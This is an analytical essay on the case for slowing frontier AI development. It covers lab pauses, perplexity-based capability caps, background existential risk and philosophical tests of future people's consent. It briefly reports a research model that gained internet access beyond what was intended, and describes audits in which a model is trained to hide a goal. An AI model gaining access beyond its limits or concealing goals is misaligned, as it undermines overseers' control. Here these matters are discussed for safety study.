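In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI down. This is a more modest request than asking anyone to use those tools. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

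In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for good results. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for about eleven days, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access. A short pause could be enough for a specific fault like this, which had a specific remedy. But nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and eleven days is unlikely to be enough time to work it out.

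Anthropic has decided to delay its next AI system by at least six weeks, which is also short by the standards of these models. Even if research were as productive as Gan assumes, six weeks of research at the usual level would remove only about a tenth of the later danger, and only if competitors waited too.

OpenAI has since proposed a longer-lasting arrangement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits on capability and promise not to cross each one until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would measure capability before the later stages of training, using *perplexity*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next fragment of text. OpenAI usually reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell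 to about 0.76.

The proposal resembles an adaptive speed limit, since each cap stays in place until companies have learned enough to lift it. But companies would set their own caps, rather than having a regulator set them as in Koh and Sanguanmoo. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays on the subject includes outside checks.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December by publishing his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results. The loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached the cap could put more effort into that instead, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. The measure can also miss differences in capability.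 Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast AI might advance under such a cap. It compares models that anyone can download and finds that, at a fixed perplexity, they still improve about 52% as fast as the best of them do overall. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, two years under the cap would bring about a year of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, nevertheless considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that let its competitors see where it stands.

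### Signs that a delay is being wasted

The clearest sign that a slowdown was doing little for safety would be that compute had not moved to safety research. If companies announced a slowdown but kept half their chips on capability research, or used all the spare ones to serve customers, they would learn little about safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a way to check, with figures on how the company divides its compute, how much of its research AI does, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

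Companies could still describe capability research as safety research, and much work mixes the two. The AI Futures Project would therefore make them publish the code and results of whatever they counted as safety research. A company that improved its models through this research would then have to share the improvements with its competitors.

Another bad sign would be models getting more capable during the delay while the methods for controlling them stayed the same. Researchers could test the methods by training a model to hide a goal and asking another team to find it. If the team, using the same tools, succeeds 90% of the time with this year's models but only 45% with next year's, much of what it learned is already out of date. In Gan's scenario, if half of all safety knowledge fades as models improve, learn-then-replay can no longer keep both promises unless research is about 7% more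 productive than he assumes.

Promises about monitoring need dates and definitions for the same reason. If OpenAI reached its first limit no closer to the milestone for crossing it than a year earlier, it would have gained time without using it. If it then made the milestone easier, the delay would have made no difference to safety. Meanwhile, a rival that had not slowed down might have closed the gap, leaving OpenAI less time to try again.

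Research that turned up bad news would still be useful. If a year's work showed that a popular safety method fails on strong models, people would be no safer that day, but they would know not to rely on it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument for waiting depends on discoveries like this, which give people a reason to stop before doing something irreversible. But someone could defend any fruitless delay this way, so researchers should say in advance what they hope to find out and by when.

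A year without accidents would be very little evidence of progress on safety. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe starts at only about half a per cent a month even at full speed, so a company that had learned nothing would probably get through its first year without one.

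## Counting the dangers of delay

While companies learn how to build superintelligence safely, the world's other dangers continue. If an engineered pandemic kills everybody fifteen years into a twenty-year slowdown, it won't matter how safe the AI transition would have been. So a delay protects later generations only if it removes more danger from AI than it adds from everything else.

Gan distinguishes *state risk*, which builds up over time, from *transition risk*, which comes from making a change, and the distinction applies to these other dangers too. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A project to cool the planet would carry a transition risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that such a project might permanently reduce the danger from climate change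 but cause a catastrophe if people botch it. Nuclear weapons are mainly a state risk and building superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, so delaying superintelligence prolongs the nuclear danger while people work to reduce the danger from AI.

### Moving quickly through dangerous levels of technology

Economists who weigh growth against catastrophe have often assumed that standing still is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reply that it isn't safe once any dangerous technology exists. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, Trammell's co-author, is an investor who used to work at OpenAI.)

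An earlier version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), sets out the reasoning step by step. Suppose the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk *X*, and humanity's chance of surviving is e<sup>−*X*</sup>. We can do the same sum over levels of technology instead of over years:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

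Each level of technology adds its hazard multiplied by the time people spend at that level. Faster progress shortens that time, so it lowers the total risk, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

Suppose humanity has to pass through ten levels of technology, each with a hazard of 0.5% a year, before it reaches safety. At ten years per level, *X* is 0.5 and the chance of getting through is 61%. At five years per level, the chance is 78%. If people stopped permanently at one of these levels, they would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Going backwards wouldn't help for long either. If a shock returned the world to the technology of 1924, the yearly danger might fall, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again.

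All this assumes that humanity can eventually reach safety. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress can't make it more likely. But faster progress can make it happen sooner, and if humanity ends in 300 years instead of 3,000, about a hundred generations will never live.

### Buying more safety with more wealth

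Growth could also reduce the danger because, for the reasons Jones gives, richer people should be willing to give up a larger share of what they could consume in exchange for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the hazard can then rise for a while before falling, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

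In their illustration, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, peaks around 2049 and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe. Long-term survival is possible only if risk aversion is above 1. With logarithmic utility, the value of extra consumption falls too slowly as people get richer, so the hazard also falls too slowly and catastrophe is eventually certain. Growth also has to stay fast enough. With the same figures, catastrophe would again be certain if technology improved by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage.

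In this illustration, skipping ahead ten years raises the chance of long-term survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. In the invented example, slower AI development raises the chance of a successful transition by 13 points, before we subtract the background danger.

### When speed adds to the danger

The argument for speed applies when acceleration moves everything forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case where it fails, in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while technology grows as a power of time. If that power is one half, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it is one and a half, humanity has no chance, because the danger grows faster than the safety measures improve.

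Fast AI development could easily be another case of this uneven progress. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, a commenter raises Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among people than work on safe AI. If so, a richer world with more researchers and computers would speed up the dangerous work more than the safe work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that getting rich sooner may mean fewer risky years overall, but adds that if transformative AI could come soon, prioritizing safer technologies for several years could be quite valuable.

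Speed may also be dangerous in itself. Suppose one step in technology takes ten years and carries a hazard of 0.5% a year, or about 5% in all. If taking the step in five years doubles the yearly hazard, the total stays at about 5%. If it quadruples the yearly hazard, the total doubles to about 10%. The invented example is like the second case, because in it a rushed AI transition is more dangerous than a slow one.

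Good policy can shift the balance back towards speed when one safety measure covers many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses costs the same whether it protects people from one risky laboratory or ten, whereas the total cost of protective equipment rises with each laboratory that has to buy its own.

The 2025 version accounts for both kinds of risk. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), the paper adds that this rate can be finite if faster experimentation raises the hazard more than proportionally. 2PM concludes that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". That doesn't follow, because if the safest rate of progress were 3% a year and the actual rate were 10%, slowing down would reduce the risk. Trammell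 and Aschenbrenner show that stopping all technology for ever is dangerous, but they don't show that AI is advancing too slowly.

Another objection is that if risk is still low but will rise to a very high peak, rushing through that peak may be a poor plan, even though the peak would be brief. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests lowering the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety, without giving up growth. For AI, this would mean moving researchers and computing power to safety work.

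### How dangerous the wait would have to be

In the invented example, the transition succeeds 75% of the time on the fast path, and 88% of the time after a twenty-year wait, provided that humanity survives the wait. If *h* is the background hazard each year, slower development is the better bet when

0.88 × (1 − *h*)<sup>20</sup> > 0.75

which is true as long as *h* is below about 0.8%. At the example's rate of 0.1% a year, the slower path succeeds about 86% of the time. At 0.8% a year, dangers other than AI would have a 15% chance of ending humanity during the wait, and a 55% chance of doing so within a century.

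If the delay improves safety less, a smaller background danger is enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose twenty years of work reduces the chance of failure from 25% to only 20%. A background danger of about 0.3% a year would then cancel the benefit. If the chance of failure falls only to 24%, about 0.07% a year is enough, so even the example's 0.1% would outweigh the benefit.

The 0.8% limit also depends on the assumption that a successful transition ends the background danger completely. Delay doesn't add to a danger that would continue at the same rate with or without superintelligence. If success only halved the background danger, the limit would double to 1.6% a year.

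The hazard might instead rise during the wait, as Bostrom expects it to when other powerful technologies arrive. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years, the slower path still succeeds 79% of the time. If it doubles every four years, the figure falls to 74%, and going fast is slightly better.

### Estimates of the background danger

Natural extinction risks are very unlikely to make a twenty-year wait too dangerous. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were one in 87,000 a year, humans would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the risk is probably lower. The survival of the wider genus *Homo* suggests that it is below one in 870,000 a year. One caution about these limits, reported in *Extinction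 of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), is that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not.

Human-made risks are larger and much harder to estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds up the figures in Ord's book *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Together with natural risks, these state risks total about 0.003% a year. Engineered pandemics and new technologies other than AI add about 8% over the century.

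The table converts several estimates into yearly averages. The philosopher David Thorstad cites the two highest, among others, in *High risk, low reward*, and they cover all causes. The 0.1% figure comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use it.

| Estimate | What it covers | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Extinction from natural causes | Probably below 0.0012% |
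| Ord, state risks only | Natural causes, nuclear war and environmental damage | 0.003% |
| Ord, all risks except AI | The same, plus engineered pandemics and other new technologies | 0.09% |
| Stern | The hazard that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for today | 0.1% |
| Participants at an Oxford conference, 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.23% |
| Martin Rees, astronomer, 2003 | Collapse of civilisation by 2100 | 0.7% |

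All of these estimates are below 0.8%, even Rees's, which counts a collapse that people might survive. So if a twenty-year delay adds 13 points of safety, the background danger is a weak argument against it. The argument becomes serious if the delay adds only one or two points, because the limit is then close to several of the estimates.

But nobody has measured the human-made risks. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that measuring a 1% chance might take a thousand trials, which is impossible when one failure ends the experiment, so his figures are judgements about the available evidence. Specialists also disagree widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that one pair of researchers called the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", while Ord put it at one in 30 this century. Only a few years after *The Precipice* came out, Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice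 revisited* that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen.

An average also doesn't show how the risk changes over time. Most of Ord's 8% comes from technologies that people haven't developed yet, so the risk over the next five years may be well below average and the risk in the 2060s well above it. That favours a short delay over a long one. It also gives some support to building superintelligence first, so that it can help humanity survive other dangerous technologies. On Ord's figures, building it first would carry a 10% risk. If humanity faced the other 8% first, the risk from AI would have to fall below about 2% for the wait to be worthwhile. However, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that people could also delay other dangerous technologies and develop defences such as vaccines first. AI may make dangerous pathogens easier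 to design, so slowing it down might also reduce part of the background risk.

### Whether the danger would ever pass

Much of the case for both caution and superintelligence depends on humanity having a long and safe future once it gets through a dangerous period. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, and Thorstad argues that its defenders have mostly assumed it.

He starts with a simple model in which every century is equally good and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity can then expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries. If the risk is 20% a century, that is four. Removing all the risk from this century would add only one more, because the next century would still carry the same risk. So people who think the world is very dangerous have less reason to expect a vast future, unless the danger is about to fall sharply.

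The value of reducing risk also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during that period and 0.1% a century afterward, and people can cut this century's risk by a tenth. The cut is worth about 16 extra centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts twenty. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do everything possible to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die within the year anyway.

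The challenge greatly reduces what is at stake in the invented example. If success cuts the hazard to 0.001% a year, humanity can expect about 75,000 good years on the fast path and 86,000 on the slower one. If the hazard stays at 20% a century whatever happens, humanity can expect about 336 and 377. (Both comparisons count a failed transition, and the years of waiting, as worth nothing.) Slower development is still better, but by 41 years rather than 11,000. The promise of existential security shrinks just as much, so the challenge is as much a problem for people who favour haste as for people who favour caution.

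Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's original argument from the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but doubts that it works. In that early model, consumption caused the danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. And Aschenbrenner assumed that societies would spend the best amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

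Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model so that technology causes the danger directly, and they think his criticism no longer applies. The change answers his point about consumption. His asteroid example is harder to answer, because the new model assumes that people could always reduce the danger by holding their consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. If they couldn't, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. The new model still assumes good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reverse their result, but say it would have to be bad enough, for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of getting rich sooner.

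With AI, one serious failure at the wrong moment could do damage that later wealth can't fix. If people lose control of AI in 2035, being richer in 2060 won't help them buy safety. Thorstad also deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, so his paper doesn't refute it. But people who rely on that possibility still have to explain how a superintelligence would keep the world safe for thousands of years.

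### A slowdown and a ban that never ends

A permanent ban could be far worse for later generations than a twenty-year slowdown. If humanity never builds superintelligence and the background hazard stays at 0.1% a year, it can expect to last about 1,000 years. On the fast path, it can expect to last 75,000 years if success cuts the hazard to 0.001%. Someone who cares about posterity could therefore favour a long slowdown and still think a permanent ban far worse than the fast path.

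The proof about stagnation assumes that all technology freezes, but a ban on superintelligence wouldn't do that. People could go on inventing vaccines, getting richer and making treaties. If these brought the hazard down to 0.001% after 200 years, humanity could expect about 82,000 years, longer than on the fast path. Later generations would still go without anything that only superintelligence could provide, perhaps including rejuvenation. Some philosophers would count that loss as an existential catastrophe if it permanently kept humanity from most of what it could have achieved.

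A ban might not last, either. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an even chance of collapsing within 70 years. Whoever broke it would probably be working in secret or in a hurry, and might be less careful than the companies it had stopped. In that case, the ban would have delayed superintelligence for a long time without preventing it from being built dangerously, unless people had used the time to learn how to build it safely.

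People could also repeal the ban if researchers found a safe way to build superintelligence, provided the officials who enforced the ban were willing to give up their powers.

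## Testing whether future people could accept the risk

Nobody born in 2200 will have agreed to what humanity does about superintelligence, but people on both sides of the debate appeal to what later generations would say. Someone who favors building it quickly can argue that anyone would accept some danger in return for centuries of health. A critic can answer that nobody would let strangers risk the whole human future. Such claims are easy to make because future people can't contradict them.

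### Actual, presumed and hypothetical consent

Future people can't give actual consent to the risks of advanced AI. A patient gives actual consent when a surgeon explains an operation and its dangers, and she agrees although she could have refused.

*Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (Hurley and Weinberg, 2015) discusses Parfit's example of a surgeon who amputates an unconscious woman's arm to save her life. The surgeon may presume that she would agree. This presumption is a guess about one real person, so evidence about her can overturn it. If she carried a card refusing blood transfusions, for instance, the surgeon shouldn't give her blood. We have no such evidence about anyone who will live in 2200. We know only what nearly everyone wants, such as not dying young and not living under a tyrant.

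Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under stated conditions, and it depends on the conditions as much as on the people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that it isn't binding. If you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before you learned it was valuable, a court can't make you sell it at that price on Wednesday. Asking what people would have agreed to can help us see whether an arrangement is fair to them, but it doesn't give us their permission.

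Expecting to benefit someone isn't the same as having their consent either. Hurley and Weinberg imagine a plastic surgeon who anaesthetises a sleeping woman and improves her looks. She may be better off, even in her own opinion, but he has wronged her. Parfit suggested that when people can't consent at the time, we should try to treat them in ways they would later endorse. Hurley and Weinberg reply that being glad afterwards shows only that a person is better off. They borrow a case in which an airline refuses to sell a Black passenger a ticket because of her race. The refusal wrongs her, even though it saves her life when the plane crashes and kills everyone on board.

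The prospect still matters, because anyone who puts other people at risk has to justify it, and a large expected gain to those people is one of the best justifications. On Hurley and Weinberg's account, it also matters whether the person imposing the risk could easily have done better for them. Someone born after a rushed AI transition could agree that it gave her generation good odds and still ask why nobody made the effort to improve them.

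### Gold from the sky

In a 1999 article on the ethics of having children, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the already comfortable people of a neighbouring island. He can't visit or contact them, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks an islander's arm. Shiffrin thinks the islander has a complaint, even though he keeps the gold and may well be better off overall.

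Now suppose a rescuer breaks an unconscious man's arm while dragging him out of a burning car. Here, too, a man ends up with a broken arm and a large overall gain, but he has no grounds for complaint. Shiffrin's explanation is that we may harm someone without his consent to save him from a greater harm, but not merely to give him something extra.

The rule seems too strict for small risks. Parents take healthy children skiing, which is dangerous and doesn't protect them from any other harm, and few people object. The rule is more convincing when the possible harm is grave and the person cannot escape it.

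AI would rescue future people in some ways and drop gold on them in others. A girl born in 2035 who gets leukaemia at five, and lives because AI found a cure, has been rescued. Superintelligence would also rescue the people of 2200 if it prevented a plague that would have left them sick and poor. But if those people would already be thirty times as rich as people are now, making them richer still would be dropping gold on them.

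The harm done in a rescue also has to be necessary. If the car door was unlocked and there was plenty of time, the rescuer can't excuse the broken arm by saying he had to pull hard. Similarly, if slower development would give the people of 2200 the same medicine and security, superintelligence may rescue them, but building it quickly doesn't. Building it quickly rescues patients who are dying now, but it would rescue the people of 2200 only from disasters that happened during the wait and still affected them, such as a nuclear war in 2045.

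Shiffrin doubts that parents can presume a child's consent to being born, and most of her reasons also apply to AI. The harm could be severe, the person couldn't easily escape it, and the presumption isn't based on anything about that particular person. Her other reason is that a child who is never conceived suffers no harm. That reason applies less well to AI, because people will be born even if superintelligence is never built, and some of them might suffer harms it could have prevented.

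### Judging a risk before or after it happens

Contractualists such as Scanlon compare individual people's complaints about a principle without adding them up, so sparing ten million people a slight discomfort can't justify killing one. They disagree about when to measure the complaints. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows how the risk will turn out, while *ex post* contractualists look at the complaints of the people who end up harmed.

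A case in Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) shows the difference. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of a full recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Every child has better prospects ex ante with the risky vaccine, but ex post about a thousand children will die, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Most people would choose the risky vaccine.

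Suikkanen (2019) discusses another difficult case for the ex ante view in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. You could clear the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of being hurt, so on the ex ante view each has a weaker complaint than you do, and you may leave the mine there. That seems wrong, because you know that someone will be maimed, and it shouldn't matter that you don't know who.

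In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Aaron James says contractualists face a fundamental dilemma. If they allow ex post complaints, which are based on the harm people end up suffering, they struggle to justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they consider only people's prospects beforehand, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

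### People nobody can name or repay

Both groups of contractualists can use the standpoints Kumar relies on, so they don't need to know who will live in 2200. It is harder to say what anyone could do for the people alive then if the risk led to harm.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses ten million people who never fly but live under flight paths. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being injured by falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. On the ex ante view, Jeb has no reason to prefer a promise of $500,000 if he is hit over an advance payment of fifty cents to everyone, because the two are worth the same to him beforehand. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the injury that his fifty cents had settled the matter.

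The same objection applies to AI. In the invented example, bad rule follows 6.25% of the fast transitions that humanity survives. Telling someone living under a permanent tyranny that her generation had a 94% chance of freedom and plenty is much like reminding Jeb of his fifty cents. No one could pay her more later either, because the tyrant would control the money.

Endörfer argues that ex post contractualists can allow flying if victims receive enough compensation. When nothing can make up for the harm, as with death, they would generally have to forbid the activity. They can make an exception if forbidding it would lead to more deaths, which is why ambulances may run red lights, though not to deliver medicine for a cold. Developing AI quickly could similarly save people who are dying now, but people living in 2200 don't need that speed.

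Endörfer's version helps critics of AI less than they might expect. He counts a possible harm in full only if somebody will almost certainly suffer it, as someone under the flight paths will. But lasting bad rule has only a 5% chance on the fast path, and if it doesn't happen, it has no victims. Contractualists might then have to discount the harm, and they disagree about how. The rule might therefore ban flights because they will kill one farmer, yet permit a 5% chance of tyranny over everyone. This looks more like a flaw in the rule than a reason to take the risk.

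Suikkanen combines the two views. If Jones loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the chamber, points the gun at Smith and pulls the trigger, Smith can complain about the risk whether or not the gun fires, and also about his death if it does. On this view, as on Kumar's, people born free after a reckless transition could complain about the gamble, though less strongly than a tyrant's subjects could. However, Suikkanen accepts that we can make the view match almost any verdict by changing how much weight we give to living under risk. We can use it to explain what later people could complain about, but not to decide how much risk is too much.

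### When the living have the stronger complaint

Ex ante contractualism may favour haste. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Gareth is trapped and will almost certainly die unless his rescuers spend all their money on saving him. They could instead spend it on safety, which would cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Gareth's complaint is much stronger than any of theirs, so on this view the rescuers should save him. His complaint would still be the strongest if there were a million other miners, even though the safety work would then save about 20,000 lives.

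A patient who will die within five years unless AI finds a cure is in much the same position as Gareth. She might have a 75% chance of a long life on the fast path, but she has almost none on the slower one. For someone living in 2200, slower development lowers the chance of bad rule from 6.25% to about 2.2%. If we compare the two one to one, the patient has the stronger complaint, however many generations come after her.

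Frick responds that contractualism covers only part of morality, so we may leave Gareth in the mine because of the number of lives at stake. Suikkanen responds that we should judge the general policy. If people always rescued whoever they could identify and never paid for prevention, everyone would live with serious risks all their lives. For AI, this means asking how we would feel about a policy that let every generation endanger all later ones to save its own patients.

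### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

The American political philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their wealth, talents and beliefs. The veil also hides which generation they belong to, so they can't favour the living over their descendants.

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people in this position should assume they were equally likely to be anyone and choose the option with the highest average wellbeing. Suppose a life in 2200 is worth 100 points after a successful AI transition and 60 if humanity never builds superintelligence. The table uses the odds from the invented example and shows average wellbeing for different values of a life under bad rule. The last column also counts never existing as zero.

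| | Bad rule worth 20 | Bad rule worth −1,000 | Bad rule worth 20, never existing worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 95 | 31 | 76 |
| Development 20 years slower | 98 | 76 | 87 |
| No superintelligence | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Slower development ranks first in every column. Fast development ranks above never building superintelligence unless bad rule is far worse than having no life. Parfit objected to calculations like the one in the last column, because a person making a choice can't suppose that she might never exist. But without that column, the test doesn't account for extinction.

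Rawls rejected Harsanyi's use of averages. He thought people behind the veil should choose society's basic rules by looking at the worst position anyone could end up in. This approach gives little guidance on how fast to develop AI, because the worst position is life under a lasting tyranny, and both the fast and the slower path could lead to one.

His principle of *just savings* is more useful. Under it, each generation should save enough to establish just institutions and keep them going, but once those are secure, it doesn't have to make its descendants any richer. If he is right, we owe the people of 2200 a society in which they can govern themselves, but not abundance. The principle gives us a strong reason to avoid lock-in and much less reason to hurry AI development to make them richer. It also limits what later generations can demand from people who are poor or dying now.

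In his later work, Rawls proposed choosing the savings principle that we would want all earlier generations to have followed. We can apply the same test to risk. If each of the last ten generations had taken a 25% chance of ending humanity's prospects, we would have had about a 6% chance of avoiding disaster. With a 12% risk each time, our chance would have been 28%, so the slower path in the example does badly too. A defender of AI can reply that no earlier gamble could have ended most other dangers, as superintelligence might, and that humanity would have to take this one only once. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on superintelligence providing lasting security.

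### The parcel on the bus

In 1978 the philosophers Richard and Val Routley compared nuclear waste to a parcel on a crowded bus. The bus is on a very long journey, and passengers get on and off. Early on, someone sends a parcel of poisonous, explosive gas to a distant stop. He knows its thin container may not last the journey, and that a bad bump or a curious passenger could break it. He says the gas may never escape, and the bus might crash first. His main excuse is that his firm is in trouble and can't afford a better container. If the firm closed, he says, his employees would lose their jobs and his village would suffer.

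The Routleys thought that none of this could justify endangering the passengers. Their parable was about people who use nuclear power and leave the waste to others. It fits AI well if most of the gains go to today's companies and customers.

It fits less well if the parcel also contains medicine for passengers who get on later. Those passengers might want the sender to put the parcel on the bus, and some might accept a small leak in return. But they would still want him to use a stronger container if he could get one. His need for money explains why he won't wait for one, but it doesn't give the passengers a reason to accept the thin one.

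### Vetoes, votes and the Faust parameter

Häggström points out that letting every affected person veto a project would in effect forbid all large projects, and so stop the technological progress that has made people so much richer. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't count as informed consent, because it leaves people unable to opt out. So Häggström wants collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought nothing of the kind existed.

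Such an election would be a great improvement for the living, but the unborn would still have no vote. On Bostrom's figures, people alive today could gain from a fast launch that was bad for later generations, so a fair and well-informed majority might choose it. A country could appoint someone to represent future people, as Wales did with its Future Generations Commissioner. But the commissioner can only advise, and even one with a veto would have to guess what future people want.

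People also differ in how much risk they would accept. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. Häggström instead describes the bargain as accepting a 2% risk in the hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. In Shiffrin's terms, Häggström describes a rescue, while Aaronson's bargain is closer to the gift of gold. Someone might accept a 2% risk for a rescue but only a much smaller risk for a theory of quantum gravity.

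A Faust parameter measures how much risk a person would accept, not how much risk there is. One commenter on Aaronson's post put the risk at 30% or more, in which case a person with a 2% limit should oppose building the technology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Aaronson wrote that he should have recognised the risks earlier.

It also matters whether the 2% applies to one model or to the whole AI transition. Häggström warns that a 2% risk for each new model soon adds up. To keep the total risk at 2% over thirty-five equally risky releases, developers would have to limit the risk of each one to about 0.06%.

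Under Frick's related test, each stage of a plan must be justifiable to everyone when it happens. He uses it to rule out a scheme that would benefit almost everyone by conducting painful experiments on a few people chosen at random. However good those people's prospects were before they were chosen, nobody could justify the experiments to them while they were happening. Similarly, if tests showed a new AI model to be dangerous, its developers couldn't defend releasing it by saying that the whole programme had looked worthwhile ten years earlier. But each release in a series could pass Frick's test even if the series as a whole was too dangerous, so the total risk needs a limit as well.

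### Deciding for posterity whatever we do

Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electricity or the car, and what right anyone would have to take AI away now. People who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s also made a choice for future people who couldn't object. Aaronson says these campaigners thought they were protecting the future, but left their descendants with more global warming.

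Refusing a technology can affect later generations as much as adopting it. Future people can't consent to any of the options, so their lack of consent doesn't by itself count against any one option more than the others. Critics who say that AI companies are gambling without future people's permission need to explain why their own plan doesn't require the same permission.

They can answer that some choices leave later people more able to decide for themselves. At today's birth rate, about 260 million people would be born in the first two years of a twenty-year wait, and most of them would be old enough to vote by the end. They could then support the launch, oppose it or ask for more time. Extinction and lock-in would take that choice away from everyone. A ban might leave it open if later governments could repeal it. But people who die during the wait would still lose the choice.

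### Applying the tests to the three options

| Test | Fast development | Development 20 years slower | No superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consent | Future people can't give it | People who grow up during the wait could | Future people can't give it, but might later repeal a ban |
| Rescue or gold | Rescues some of the living; does little for people in 2200 that waiting wouldn't | A rescue if it prevents later disasters or disease | Withholds any rescue that only superintelligence could provide |
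| Prospects beforehand | People in 2200 can object to the extra risk | Patients who would die waiting can object | Anyone whom only superintelligence could save can object |
| Complaints afterwards | Victims of bad rule | Victims of bad rule, who are less likely to exist | Victims of diseases and disasters it could have prevented |
| Veil of ignorance, using averages | Usually better than no superintelligence | Best in the invented example | Better than haste only if bad rule is terrible |
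| Just savings | Endangers free institutions to bring wealth sooner | Protects them better if people use the time well | Enough if free institutions can last without it |

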